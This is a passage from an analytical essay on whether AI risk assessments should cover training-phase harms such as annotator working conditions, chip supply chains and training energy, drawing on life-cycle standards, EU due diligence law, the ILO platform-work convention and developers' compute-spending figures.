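The evidence for this claim about how readers behave is suggestive but thin. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call the 2022 taxonomy a notable attempt to classify the risks of foundation models, and don't mention in that passage that it leaves out training. It was also one of the eight papers they used to start part of their literature search, but so was Bender and colleagues' paper. Widder and Nafus think model cards may appeal to developers partly because a declaration seems to settle the matter. To test the claim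 properly, researchers could give the taxonomy to two groups of practitioners, one with the scope statement and one without, and see whether the group without it listed fewer training harms when planning an assessment.

Even if the objection is right, it doesn't require a whole-life assessment. Weidinger and colleagues could have answered most of it by adding the row "harms during training: not assessed here" to the taxonomy. Anyone who copied the list would then also have copied the notice that these harms were left out.

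Longer lists have the same problem, and it may be worse because they look more complete. Solaiman and colleagues have a category for data workers but none for the people who mine metals or assemble chips. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues discuss unfair labelling work but don't mention annotators or labour in any of their 14 headings. Solaiman and colleagues describe their categories as "non-exhaustive", but that is also a scope statement, which readers can forget just as easily.

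### What the existing attempts prove

The works here offer only limited support for the common argument that whole-life assessment is practical because people have already done it. Solaiman and colleagues show that a large and varied group can agree on categories and find methods for them, but they don't evaluate any particular model. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues review literature. Crawford and Joler did follow one product from mining to disposal, but they concede that its full scale is too complex, and too hidden by intellectual property law, for anyone to grasp completely.

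Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge obstacles to this kind of assessment. Crowd work is weakly regulated, so it often leaves little or no documentation. Outsourcing complicates reporting, and workers with insecure jobs may be afraid to record bad conditions. Developers often have no control over "Scope 3" emissions, the indirect emissions from their suppliers and customers, and need more data from equipment makers and data centres to estimate them.

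As with measurability, the obstacles are much greater for hardware than for electricity or annotation. An assessment that covered electricity and annotation properly and marked hardware as unknown would not cover the model's whole life, but it would give readers much more information than the 2021 taxonomy requires.

### Severe harms on a crowded list

Assessors have limited time, and checking annotators' rest breaks leaves them less of it to test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Solaiman and colleagues' advice to treat all categories as equally important is therefore open to objection. They reason that each evaluation gives only limited information about its type of impact, but weak evidence about two harms doesn't make them equally bad.

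Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think the neglected harms are instead those to workers and natural resources. They complain that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process concentrated on catastrophic risks, which they call largely speculative, and gave little attention to unfair labour and resource extraction. Only two of the 167 papers they reviewed addressed extreme risks to individuals or society. "Speculative" is now a poor description, at least for cyber attacks, because by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. But their complaint about neglected labour doesn't depend on catastrophic risks being speculative, and an assessment can put severe risks first and still include lesser ones.

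In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) warn against defining stakeholders so broadly that the term covers all the world's suffering. They prefer to count those who have something at risk in the system. Annotators clearly meet that test, as do people who share a water source with a data centre.

Widder and Nafus give better evidence for the worry about breadth, though they weren't writing about catastrophic risk. One engineer found a privacy questionnaire full of details his team neither knew nor cared about. Other teams handed their ethics paperwork to contractors. Widder and Nafus expect long lists of possible harms to have limited success when the people filling them in can't see or control the causes. If a developer adds thirty questions about mines and wages to a form for software engineers, it will probably get poor answers. Purchasing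 staff should answer the questions about wages, and the weapons experts needn't see them.

### Who answers for the harm

A wider assessment covers more companies, and each can blame the others. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions that make accountability for AI unachievable. In one, so many teams or levels of an organisation share responsibility that nobody can identify a single person or body to answer for a bad outcome. Supply chains and outsourcing spread the problem across several organisations.

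Critics can use this evidence to argue that when one assessment covers everything from mining to the finished chatbot, no one is held accountable. Supporters of whole-life assessment can use it to reply that responsibility is already diffuse, and that leaving out upstream harm only makes this harder to notice.

The reply is persuasive only if the assessment specifies who should do what. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while one party remains primarily responsible. The proposal concerns organisations that use AI and inherit risks from their suppliers, but it also gives sensible results for the training phase. A developer that writes the labelling instructions and chooses the contractor ranks high on all four criteria for harm to annotators. It also ranks high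 for the electricity used in training, because it decides the size of the run and often its location. It contributes little to an accident in a mine several suppliers away and probably knows little about it, though it may have some influence through the terms on which it buys chips.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention keeps it from happening. If traumatic material has made an annotator ill, recourse could be a transfer to other work, repair could be treatment, reparation could be a payment, and prevention could be a limit on the next person's exposure. A contractor can arrange the transfer, but it may not be able to afford the rest unless the developer pays more. An assessment that names the party able to provide each response is harder to ignore than one that lists "labour concerns".

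### Wrongs that many models share

Some harms can't be attributed to a single model. Crawford uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation" of politics, labour, culture and capital, and a developer's report on one language model covers very little of that. The same chips may train several models in succession. The same contractor may label data for five developers, and if it underpays its workers, all five developers might describe those workers in their assessments, or each might assume that another has covered them.

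A report can't fix the underlying problem either. A developer that raises annotators' pay may lose business to rivals that don't, and a system card won't change the minimum wage in the annotators' country. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also blame the concentration of data, computing power and skills in a handful of companies, and none of those companies is likely to remedy that in its own risk assessment.

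A report can still be useful if it doesn't fix the harm it describes. Weidinger and colleagues included stereotyping in their taxonomy, although no developer can abolish prejudice, because developers can measure how much their own model contributes to it. A developer can likewise report what it paid for annotation and under what conditions, even if the whole industry pays badly. If five developers share a contractor, a labour inspector could then deal with that contractor once on behalf of all their annotators. The inspector would first need the contractor's name, which the developers already have.

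## The case for examining training-phase harms with separate instruments

On the separate-instruments view, training-phase harms matter as much as harms to users but should be examined through other procedures. The view is attractive mainly because those procedures can enforce remedies that a system card cannot, as when a labour inspector orders a labelling contractor to pay its staff properly. If this view is right, Weidinger and colleagues were justified in leaving those harms out of their 2021 paper, provided that somebody examines them elsewhere.

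The older procedures also suit harms that several models share, since one inspection of a labelling office can cover its work for all the developers it serves.

### How the older procedures work

The main rules of life-cycle assessment are in ISO 14044, an international standard from 2006, of which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management* (2009) is an identical edition. A study has four phases:

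1. **Goal and scope.** The analysts state what the study is for and which processes it includes. They also choose a functional unit, the measured amount of service to which they relate every burden. For a language model, this could be one answered request.
2. **Inventory.** They record the materials and energy that go into each process, and the products, waste and emissions that come out.
3. **Impact assessment.** They convert those flows into effects such as global warming, using factors that bring different gases to a common unit.
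4. **Interpretation.** They check whether the data are complete and whether the conclusions survive a change in the assumptions.

Take the made-up model from earlier, which emitted 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in training and 3,000 tonnes in each of two years of operation. Suppose that making the training servers emitted another 30,000 tonnes, that the servers last five years, and that the training run occupied them for four months. Dividing by time gives the run 4/60 of the servers' emissions, or 2,000 tonnes. If the model answers 9 billion requests in its two years, and we ignore the manufacture of the servers that answer them, then:

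(10,000 + 2,000 + 6,000) tonnes ÷ 9 billion requests = 2 grams per request

Excluding training would reduce the result to 0.67 grams, a third of the full figure. An analyst who divided the servers' emissions according to electricity use instead of time might get a different result, which is why ISO 14044 requires analysts to describe how they allocate shared burdens.

Life-cycle assessment suits the energy and hardware behind a model, but it covers only environmental effects, so it can't assess harms to annotators. It also isn't a legal check, because its standard excludes regulatory use from the intended purposes. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) recommends that governments make standardised life-cycle assessments a condition of releasing a model.

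Corporate greenhouse gas accounting sorts a company's annual emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, for example from gas turbines beside its data centre. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity, heat or cooling it buys. Scope 3 is everything else in its value chain, including the manufacture of its chips. If a developer trains a model on grid power in its own data centre, the emissions usually fall under its scope 2. If it rents the servers, they usually fall under the cloud company's scope 2 and the developer's scope 3.

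Schön and colleagues note that Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, and that Microsoft has reported a 29% rise since 2020, largely because of AI infrastructure. Both figures cover the whole company, so nobody can work out from them what any one model emitted.

In human rights due diligence, a company looks for harm to people in its own business and among its suppliers. It tries to prevent or stop what it finds, remedies harm it has helped cause, hears complaints and reports publicly. Because the process follows business relationships across borders, it can reach places where the company's national labour law doesn't apply.

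Labour law sets minimum pay, limits working hours and requires safe conditions, and inspectors and courts enforce it. It normally applies in the country where the work happens, and most of its duties fall on the employer. A Californian developer doesn't employ the annotators its contractor pays in Nairobi, and a self-employed annotator may have no employer.

Before a data centre opens, its operator usually needs environmental permits from local or national authorities, which can limit the exhaust from its generators, the water it draws and the noise it makes. An authority can refuse a permit before any harm occurs, an advantage over most kinds of reporting. But permits apply to particular places, so a data centre's permit covers pollution at its own site, and the power station that supplies it has a separate one. Neither permit normally distinguishes a training run from other computing.

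### When it is sound to defer a harm

An assessor who leaves a harm for others to examine needs to know that omitting it won't distort the assessment and that someone will actually examine it.

Under ISO 14044, analysts may delete a life-cycle stage only if doing so "does not significantly change the overall conclusions of the study". They must clearly state any omission and explain the reasons for it and its implications.

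Whether a study can leave something out depends on the study's purpose. In the example above, a study of emissions per request could not leave out training, because that would cut the result by two thirds. But a study that only compared two cooling systems for the servers that answer requests could safely leave it out, because training would add the same amount to both options.

The standard also warns analysts against leaving out inputs just because they weigh little. The precious metals in a server make up a tiny share of its mass, for example, but mining them can do a lot of damage. Analysts should therefore consider energy and environmental significance as well as mass.

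ISO 14044 doesn't require anyone else to study what the analysts omit. A deferral, however, is only as good as the procedure it relies on. It seems sound if:

- a particular procedure covers the harm in the country where it happens;
- that procedure is in force, and somebody has the duty and the power to carry it out;
- its findings are detailed enough to connect the harm to the model, or at least to the developer;
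- those findings reach the people who decide whether to train or release the model.

A supporter of separate instruments could object that these conditions are too demanding. Fossil-fuel power stations in the EU must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, under a cap that falls over time. This puts a price on emissions from training runs even if nobody knows which run caused them. The objection is a good one if the aim is only to limit the harm, but a developer deciding whether a new model is worth its emissions still needs a figure for that model.

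### The 2021 scope statement under the ISO rule

ISO 14044, a standard for environmental studies, is a useful comparison because it comes from a field with long experience of deciding what to leave out of a study. Weidinger and colleagues never claimed to follow it.

*Is the omission clear?* Yes, although they later blur the boundary by using figures for training emissions in the entry on operation.

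*Do they give reasons?* No, neither in 2021 nor in the 2022 version.

The paper lists the subjects it leaves out but hardly explains what their absence means for an organisation that uses the 21 risks as a checklist. It would have been enough to warn that a developer could work through the whole list without considering its annotators.

Whether including training would change the conclusions depends on how broadly we read them. If they are only that operating a language model carries 21 kinds of risk, they stay the same. But the taxonomy was meant to support decisions by organisations that work on language models. For that purpose, the list would change significantly, because annotation and hardware would each need at least one more entry. The 2022 version was also presented as comprehensive, which makes the broader reading more natural.

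Energy is a harder case, because Weidinger and colleagues suspected that operation would use more of it than training. Training GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tonnes. If its use had gone on to emit 50,000 tonnes, training would have been about 1% of the total, and leaving it out would have made little difference. If use had emitted only 500 tonnes, training would have been more than half. Weidinger and colleagues had too little evidence about operation to say which was closer to the truth, so they couldn't have shown that leaving out training was harmless.

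A paragraph of explanation would have fixed most of these faults, but it could not have guaranteed that anyone would examine the deferred harms, because that depends largely on the law.

### What the law covers in December 2026

Three test cases show how far the main rules reach:

| Rules | Annotator hired through a contractor | Worker in a chip plant | Emissions of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
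| EU due diligence directive | Yes, if the developer is large enough, but only once national laws apply | Yes, on the same terms, though further down the chain | Probably not |
| International platform-work convention | Only if a platform organises the work, and not yet in force | No | No |
| EU data-centre rules | No | No | Only within a data centre's totals |
| US emissions reporting | No | No | Only within a site's or company's totals |

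Ordinary labour law also protects chip-plant workers, and annotators who are employees, in the country where they work. How much it helps them depends on the country's standards and how well it enforces them.

### Due diligence after the Omnibus cuts

The most promising law for labour and supply chains is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024). It requires very large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment. In February 2026 the EU narrowed it through the "Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU sustainability rules.

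The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from the original thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million. A company from outside the EU is usually covered if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, whatever its headcount. A company has to meet the conditions for two years in a row, and a parent company can qualify on the figures for its whole group.

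Google's parent company and Microsoft are easily large enough to be covered by the directive. A younger American developer is covered only if its European sales pass the threshold, and an independent European developer with 3,000 employees would normally not be covered, whatever its sales. Whether an annotator gets this protection therefore depends on the developer's size, even if two developers use the same contractor and labelling office.

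For companies that do qualify, the directive covers a "chain of activities" that includes both direct and indirect business partners and goes back to the extraction of raw materials. The chain also includes the development of a product or service, which describes annotation well. A labelling contractor would be a direct business partner, and if it passed the work to a smaller firm, that firm would be an indirect partner and still part of the chain.

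A company first has to carry out a scoping exercise, using only "reasonably available information" to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then examines those areas in depth, but may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get it another way.

This could let a company overlook harms that nobody has documented. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI firms often disclose little about the suppliers they depend on. Harms in annotation should be harder to overlook, and a large developer could hardly claim to be unaware of them, because companies may use independent reports and some are easy to find. In March 2026, for example, SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, published an article on annotation work titled *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*.

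If the company can't deal with every harm at once, it can also prioritise, but it must start with the most severe and most likely. It won't face penalties merely for leaving a less significant harm until later. A developer that learns of deaths in a mine and low pay in a labelling office may therefore deal with the mine first, which is sensible but could leave annotators underpaid for a long time.

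A chip-plant worker is usually further down the developer's supply chain than an annotator is. The developer may buy its chips from a designer that pays another firm to make them, which makes the plant an indirect partner. Where several areas are equally risky, the developer may begin with those that involve its direct partners, and so assess the plant later. But if the chip designer is large enough to come under the directive, the plant is the designer's direct partner, and the worker's conditions are more likely to be assessed.

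One provision could help with untraceable suppliers. Under it, a business partner can keep its trade secrets but can't use that protection to hide who its direct and indirect partners are when the company needs to know for due diligence. A developer could therefore press its chip supplier for the names of firms further back in the supply chain.

The carbon dioxide from a training run probably falls outside the directive, because an environmental harm counts only if it results from breaching one of the prohibitions or obligations in an annex. These cover matters such as mercury, hazardous waste, and pollution that damages people's health or water supply. The Omnibus also removed a separate duty for companies to adopt a plan to reduce their effect on the climate.

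Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the amended due diligence rules into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). Until then, a developer that leaves harms to annotators for this directive to address is relying on future law.

### Platform work and the annotator's contract

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions agree on labour standards. In June 2026 it adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193), its first binding standard specifically for platform work. The convention applies to businesses that use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request, including online work. It covers self-employed people as well as employees. Amanda Brown, who spoke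 for workers in the negotiations, said it covers people who label data for AI, People Matters reported.

The convention would give self-employed annotators some of the protections they lack. Governments that ratify it must take measures to prevent work-related illness and injury, whatever the worker's contract says. Workers would have the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. If an automated system suspends their account or withholds their pay, they could ask for a review with human involvement.

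It is less certain that the right to leave covers traumatic material. De Stefano (2026), a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the right applies, for example, to an online worker who would otherwise have to keep viewing harmful content without protection. A platform could reply that distress which builds up over months isn't an "imminent" danger. The duty to prevent illness looks like a firmer basis for limits on exposure, because it doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

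The rules on pay are weaker still. A platform must pay an employee at least the minimum wage, if the country has one, but for a self-employed annotator the government only has to consider whether to apply a similar rule.

Whether the convention covers an annotator who works through a contractor depends on how the contractor organises the work. Someone who logs in to a labelling platform for individual tasks fits the definition of a platform worker well, even if an agency stands between them and the platform. Ratifying governments that allow such intermediaries must divide responsibilities between the intermediaries and the platforms. But someone with an ordinary job in a labelling office, where managers hand out the tasks, probably isn't a platform worker.

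If the office uses software to assign tasks and measure speed, its staff may face much the same automated control as platform workers without the same safeguards. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* describes this mismatch in conventional workplaces generally. Office staff still have the advantage of ordinary employment law, including any minimum wage.

In both cases, most of the duties fall on the platform or the intermediary. A developer that only orders labelled data is the customer, and the convention gives it no general duty to check how the annotators live or what they earn. The due diligence directive could impose that duty, so the two laws would work better together than alone.

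Each ratifying country applies the convention to people who work in its territory and to platforms and intermediaries that operate there. An annotator in Kenya would therefore be best protected if Kenya ratified it, even if the developer's country did not. Governments can exclude limited categories of workers or platforms where they see substantial special problems.

The conference adopted the text by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. RIPESS (2026), a network of social-economy organisations, reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and 11 others, including Germany, the United Kingdom and India, abstained. Littler, an employment law firm, thinks the United States is unlikely to ratify but expects dozens of other countries to do so (*ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*). In September, unions in Mauritius were pressing their government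 to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

The convention takes effect twelve months after two countries register their ratifications. The ILO adopted it on 12 June 2026, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027.

### Data-centre rules and a single training run

EU rules have required operators of larger data centres to report their energy and water use since 2024. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission also published a common rating scheme. It applies to individual data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and the first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* describes grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency.

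These rules should make data centres easier to compare, but they won't show the emissions of a training run, because one building can host training, chatbots and video storage in the same week, and a long run can be spread over several buildings. The EU scheme also doesn't apply to runs outside the EU, such as those in Texas.

A data centre can also earn a good efficiency grade while using a lot of electricity. Engineers often measure efficiency by dividing a centre's total electricity use by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a lower ratio is better. A training run that needs 50 gigawatt-hours for computing uses 55 in total at a centre with a ratio of 1.1, while a run that needs 5 gigawatt-hours uses 7.5 at a centre with a ratio of 1.5. The first run uses more than seven times as much electricity as the second, even though its centre is more efficient.

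The EU may go further. *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Such standards could cut the electricity that data centres waste. But they would still apply to the building, so they wouldn't help a developer or the public judge whether a particular model was worth training.

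The United States has addressed this mainly through emissions reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency's reporting programme was designed mainly for sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and it counts the fuel a data centre burns on site. A data centre that runs its own gas turbines might therefore reach the threshold, but it would not if it took the same amount of electricity from the grid. In September 2025 the agency proposed ending most of the programme.

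California's SB 253, a 2023 climate disclosure law, covers companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue of more than $1 billion. As enacted, it requires them to report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027. These requirements should cover large developers whether they own or rent their servers, but the reported figures are annual company totals, which don't separate a training run's emissions from those of the company's other activities.

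Anyone who wants to know how much energy a single training run used has to get the figure from the developer or its cloud provider. The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring this figure than any of the data-centre rules, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption.

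## Whether training and operation can be told apart

In the simplest case, a developer trains a model once, releases it and never changes it, so training stops and operation starts at a definite point. Leading developers rarely work this way, but people who disagree about what a risk assessment should cover still tend to assume that such a point exists.

An assessor could separate training from operation by date, using the model's release as the boundary. The assessor could also separate them by type of computation, counting changes to the model's parameters as training and inference as operation, or by purpose, according to whether the work builds a model or answers somebody's request. These methods agree in simple cases but often give different results in practice.

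### Inference that happens during training

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write answers in order to be trained. The developer gives it a problem, the model writes several answers, and a program or a second model scores them. In one common version of the method, the training software compares each score with the average for that problem:

adjustment = score − average score

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software changes the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A single pass through 100,000 problems produces 800,000 answers that no user asked for.

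An assessor who sorts by type of computation would count generating answers during training as operation, because the chips do the same work as when a customer asks a question. Sorting by purpose is more sensible and would count it as training, because the developer is building the model and uses the electricity even if nobody ever uses the model.

Purpose is less helpful for telling training from operation when one model writes training data for another. A developer can have an existing model produce thousands of worked solutions, discard the bad ones and train a new model on the rest. This is operation for the old model and training for the new one, and the two models may belong to different companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges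 from its model Claude. Answering those requests was part of operating Claude, but for MiniMax it was a way of gathering data. The energy used to answer them would appear only in Anthropic's assessment if both companies assessed only operation, but it could appear twice if both assessed the whole life of their models.

Developers also use finished models to help develop new ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay. When an agent writes code for the next model, that work is both the operation of a finished model and part of the next one's development.

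### Runs that never become a product

Before the run that produces a released model, developers try out ideas at smaller scales and train some models that they never release. This work is separate from operation, but it is hard to assign to a particular model. One experiment may inform several later models, or show only that an idea doesn't work. A system card for a released model can leave out such experiments and still describe that model's own training run accurately.

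An assessor could divide the harm from experiments among the models released that year, in proportion to the harm from their final training runs. This is simple, but it attributes harm to that year's models from research that may only benefit later ones. It also doesn't work if a company spends a year on research and releases nothing.

The problem would be minor if experiments were cheap, but they seem to take up most of the computing that goes into development.

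### How developers divide their computing

The best-documented year of spending on computing is OpenAI's 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which put research at $2 billion and all research and development (R&D) computing, including training, at $5 billion.

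It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values from within those ranges give, for example:

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $346 million

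All the final runs together came to roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D computing.

Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI's data, checked whether other companies showed the same pattern. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu used this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

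Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. If a run needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations and uses chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2 an hour, it takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million at 25% utilisation. At 10% utilisation, it costs $16.9 million. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because it involves so much inference, so a dollar spent on it buys fewer operations.

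They found that final runs made up 22.6% of R&D computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to 12.2% without that model's family. All these figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Epoch AI has also compared R&D computing with inference at Anthropic and the two Chinese companies. The figures for Anthropic rest on press reports. For instance, Epoch AI calculated its inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion.

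| Developer and period | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The split between training and inference can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's R&D and inference roughly level in 2025. For 2026, The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training, while Sacra, an investment research firm, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. On these figures, training would take 69% of the combined total, but the two projections may use different definitions, and actual spending may have differed from both.

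Anthropic's 2026 figures are firmer but harder to divide between training and operation. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus for investors puts computing costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The third-quarter figure was $9.9 billion. Sacra points out that Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing costs includes spending on more than serving customers. The whole amount therefore shouldn't be treated as the cost of operation.

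### Narrow and broad definitions

On a narrow definition, only the final run counts as training. On a broad one, all research and development does. OpenAI's $6.8 billion for 2024 looks very different under each:

| Activity | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $0.5 billion (7%) | $5 billion (74%) |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion (26%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| Neither | $4.5 billion (66%) | None |

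Under the narrow definition, OpenAI spent more than three times as much on serving users as on training, but under the broad one it spent almost three times as much on training as on serving users. Although spending is only a rough guide to energy use, a reader could use the same accounts to argue for or against Weidinger and colleagues' suspicion that operation would use more energy than training.

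The definition of training can also change which model appears to have used more computing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more when experiments are included.

Even the cost of serving users depends on whose computers are counted. The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the high estimate for this computing at roughly 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If the same ratio had applied to spending in 2024, inference would have cost $3.5 billion, and the broad share for training would have fallen from 74% to 59%.

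The broad definition is better for assessing training-phase harms, since an experiment uses electricity and chips whether or not it leads to a product. The narrow one leaves two thirds of OpenAI's computing in neither phase, so an assessor could easily overlook it. But the broad definition covers a company's work over a year, and someone who wants a figure for a single model still has to decide how to divide the experiments among models.

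### Updates after release

A released model may go through many more rounds of training. In its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI allowed for further OpenAI models that were mostly updates of GPT-4o, including versions that could generate images or search the web. It was so unsure how much computing they took that it assumed anywhere from 1% to 100% of the amount used for the original.

Treating each version as a separate model solves part of the problem. If an annotator ranks answers in June for an update released in July, the work belongs to the training phase of the July version, even though the product has been on sale since January. But the assessor then needs a new assessment for every version, or at least a rule for when an update is large enough to require one.

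Versions are hard to separate in operation too. Epoch AI estimated what GPT-5 cost to run between August and December 2025 by grouping together all the OpenAI models in service at the time. It arrived at $4 billion by assuming that those months accounted for the same share of the year's inference as of the year's revenue.

Sorting risks by date raises the same difficulty. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects risks from 74 existing lists and codes each as occurring before deployment, after deployment or "other". Harm to the annotator in June comes before the deployment of one version and after the deployment of another. "Other" covers both risks that span the two periods and risks whose source gives no clear time, so the number of risks in that category can't show how often the phases overlap. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their classification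 by cause "simplifies a more complex reality", but their example is of people and AI systems causing harm together, not of timing.

### Users and reviewers

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad. A developer can collect those ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as scores in reinforcement learning. The developer can also fine-tune a model on the conversations. Somebody who asks for medical advice and then clicks thumbs-down may, without knowing it, be helping to train a later model while using the current one.

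If a developer takes users' conversations without consent to train a new model, the harm could be classified under operation, because it happens while people are using a finished model, or under training, because that is what the data is for. Scatterlab's harvesting of data for Lee Luda was easier to classify because it took place before anyone had used that chatbot.

Paid reviewers' work is even harder to classify. Suppose a reviewer reads a violent conversation that a filter has flagged and decides whether to suspend the user's account, which is part of running the service. Three months later, the developer adds that decision to a set of training examples. If the phase depends on the purpose the work serves, the reviewer's distress was a harm of operation when it happened and later became partly a training-phase harm, although neither the work nor the distress had changed.

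It would be more sensible to classify the work by what the reviewer is doing at the time, and to note any later use of the results. Otherwise a company that assessed only operation could exclude its reviewers by relabelling them as data workers.

### Chips that serve both phases

Developers can move chips between research and serving users. OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from its research division in March 2025, when a new image feature brought a rush of users to ChatGPT, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* in the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha. Anthropic has built software that decides which work to run on which chips across several cloud companies, Forlini reports. Not all capacity can be moved this way, because when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers, the developer may have no control over the computers.

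An assessor can divide the harm from producing a chip between training and operation by the time the chip spends on each, as in the earlier example of the training servers. OpenAI devoted about half of its computing to inference in 2025, so about half of the harm from producing that hardware would belong to operation. But an injury in a mine or a chip plant happens long before anyone knows how a particular chip will be used, so for a new chip the assessor can only forecast the split.

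### Which harms the line sorts

The question used to separate GPT-3's emissions from its biases also helps with the hard cases: would the harm still have happened if the developer had finished the model and then shelved it? By this test, pretraining emissions and harms from annotation before the first release clearly count as training harms, while biased hiring decisions count as operational ones. The electricity used for reinforcement learning and failed experiments also counts towards training, even though nobody can say which model the experiments belong to.

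The line is much less clear for hardware, because the developer may have bought some chips only to meet user demand and would have used others for research anyway. It is also unclear for updates, since shelving the January version might have prevented the annotation work in June, or the developer might have hired the same people for a different model. Computing used to generate training data for another company's model depends on one company's release and contributes to the other's training, so it belongs in both assessments, with a note to prevent double counting.

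Harms to reviewers of live conversations, and to users whose conversations a developer takes without consent, belong to operation, because without a release there would have been no conversations to read or take. An assessor who covers only operation should therefore still include these harms, along with a share of the harm from making the chips that serve users. The 2021 scope statement excluded annotators' working conditions and hardware supply chains entirely, which is more than a focus on operation can justify.

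## What leaving out annotator labour omits

Weidinger and colleagues dealt with annotators' working conditions in one line of their 2021 scope statement. That line covers several quite different jobs. The evidence about these jobs comes mostly from small surveys, interviews, journalism and lawsuits, so it is more useful for establishing that a harm occurs than for estimating how often.

### The jobs

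Some annotators label data by marking what a picture or passage contains. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, describes zooming in on crime-scene photographs and outlining the wounds of dead people. A model needs thousands of such images to learn to write autopsy reports.

Some annotators write prompts and good answers for fine-tuning, rank a model's answers from best to worst, or test a model by trying to provoke bad answers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, includes one worker's account of two-hour tests of this last kind on Outlier, a platform owned by the US company Scale AI. According to the worker, anyone who couldn't get a bad answer from the model in that time earned nothing.

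Some projects buy personal material. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes one that asked people for ten photographs and ten short videos of their identity documents. Americans received $25, Brazilians $9 and Indians $7, and the advertisement didn't mention where the documents would end up.

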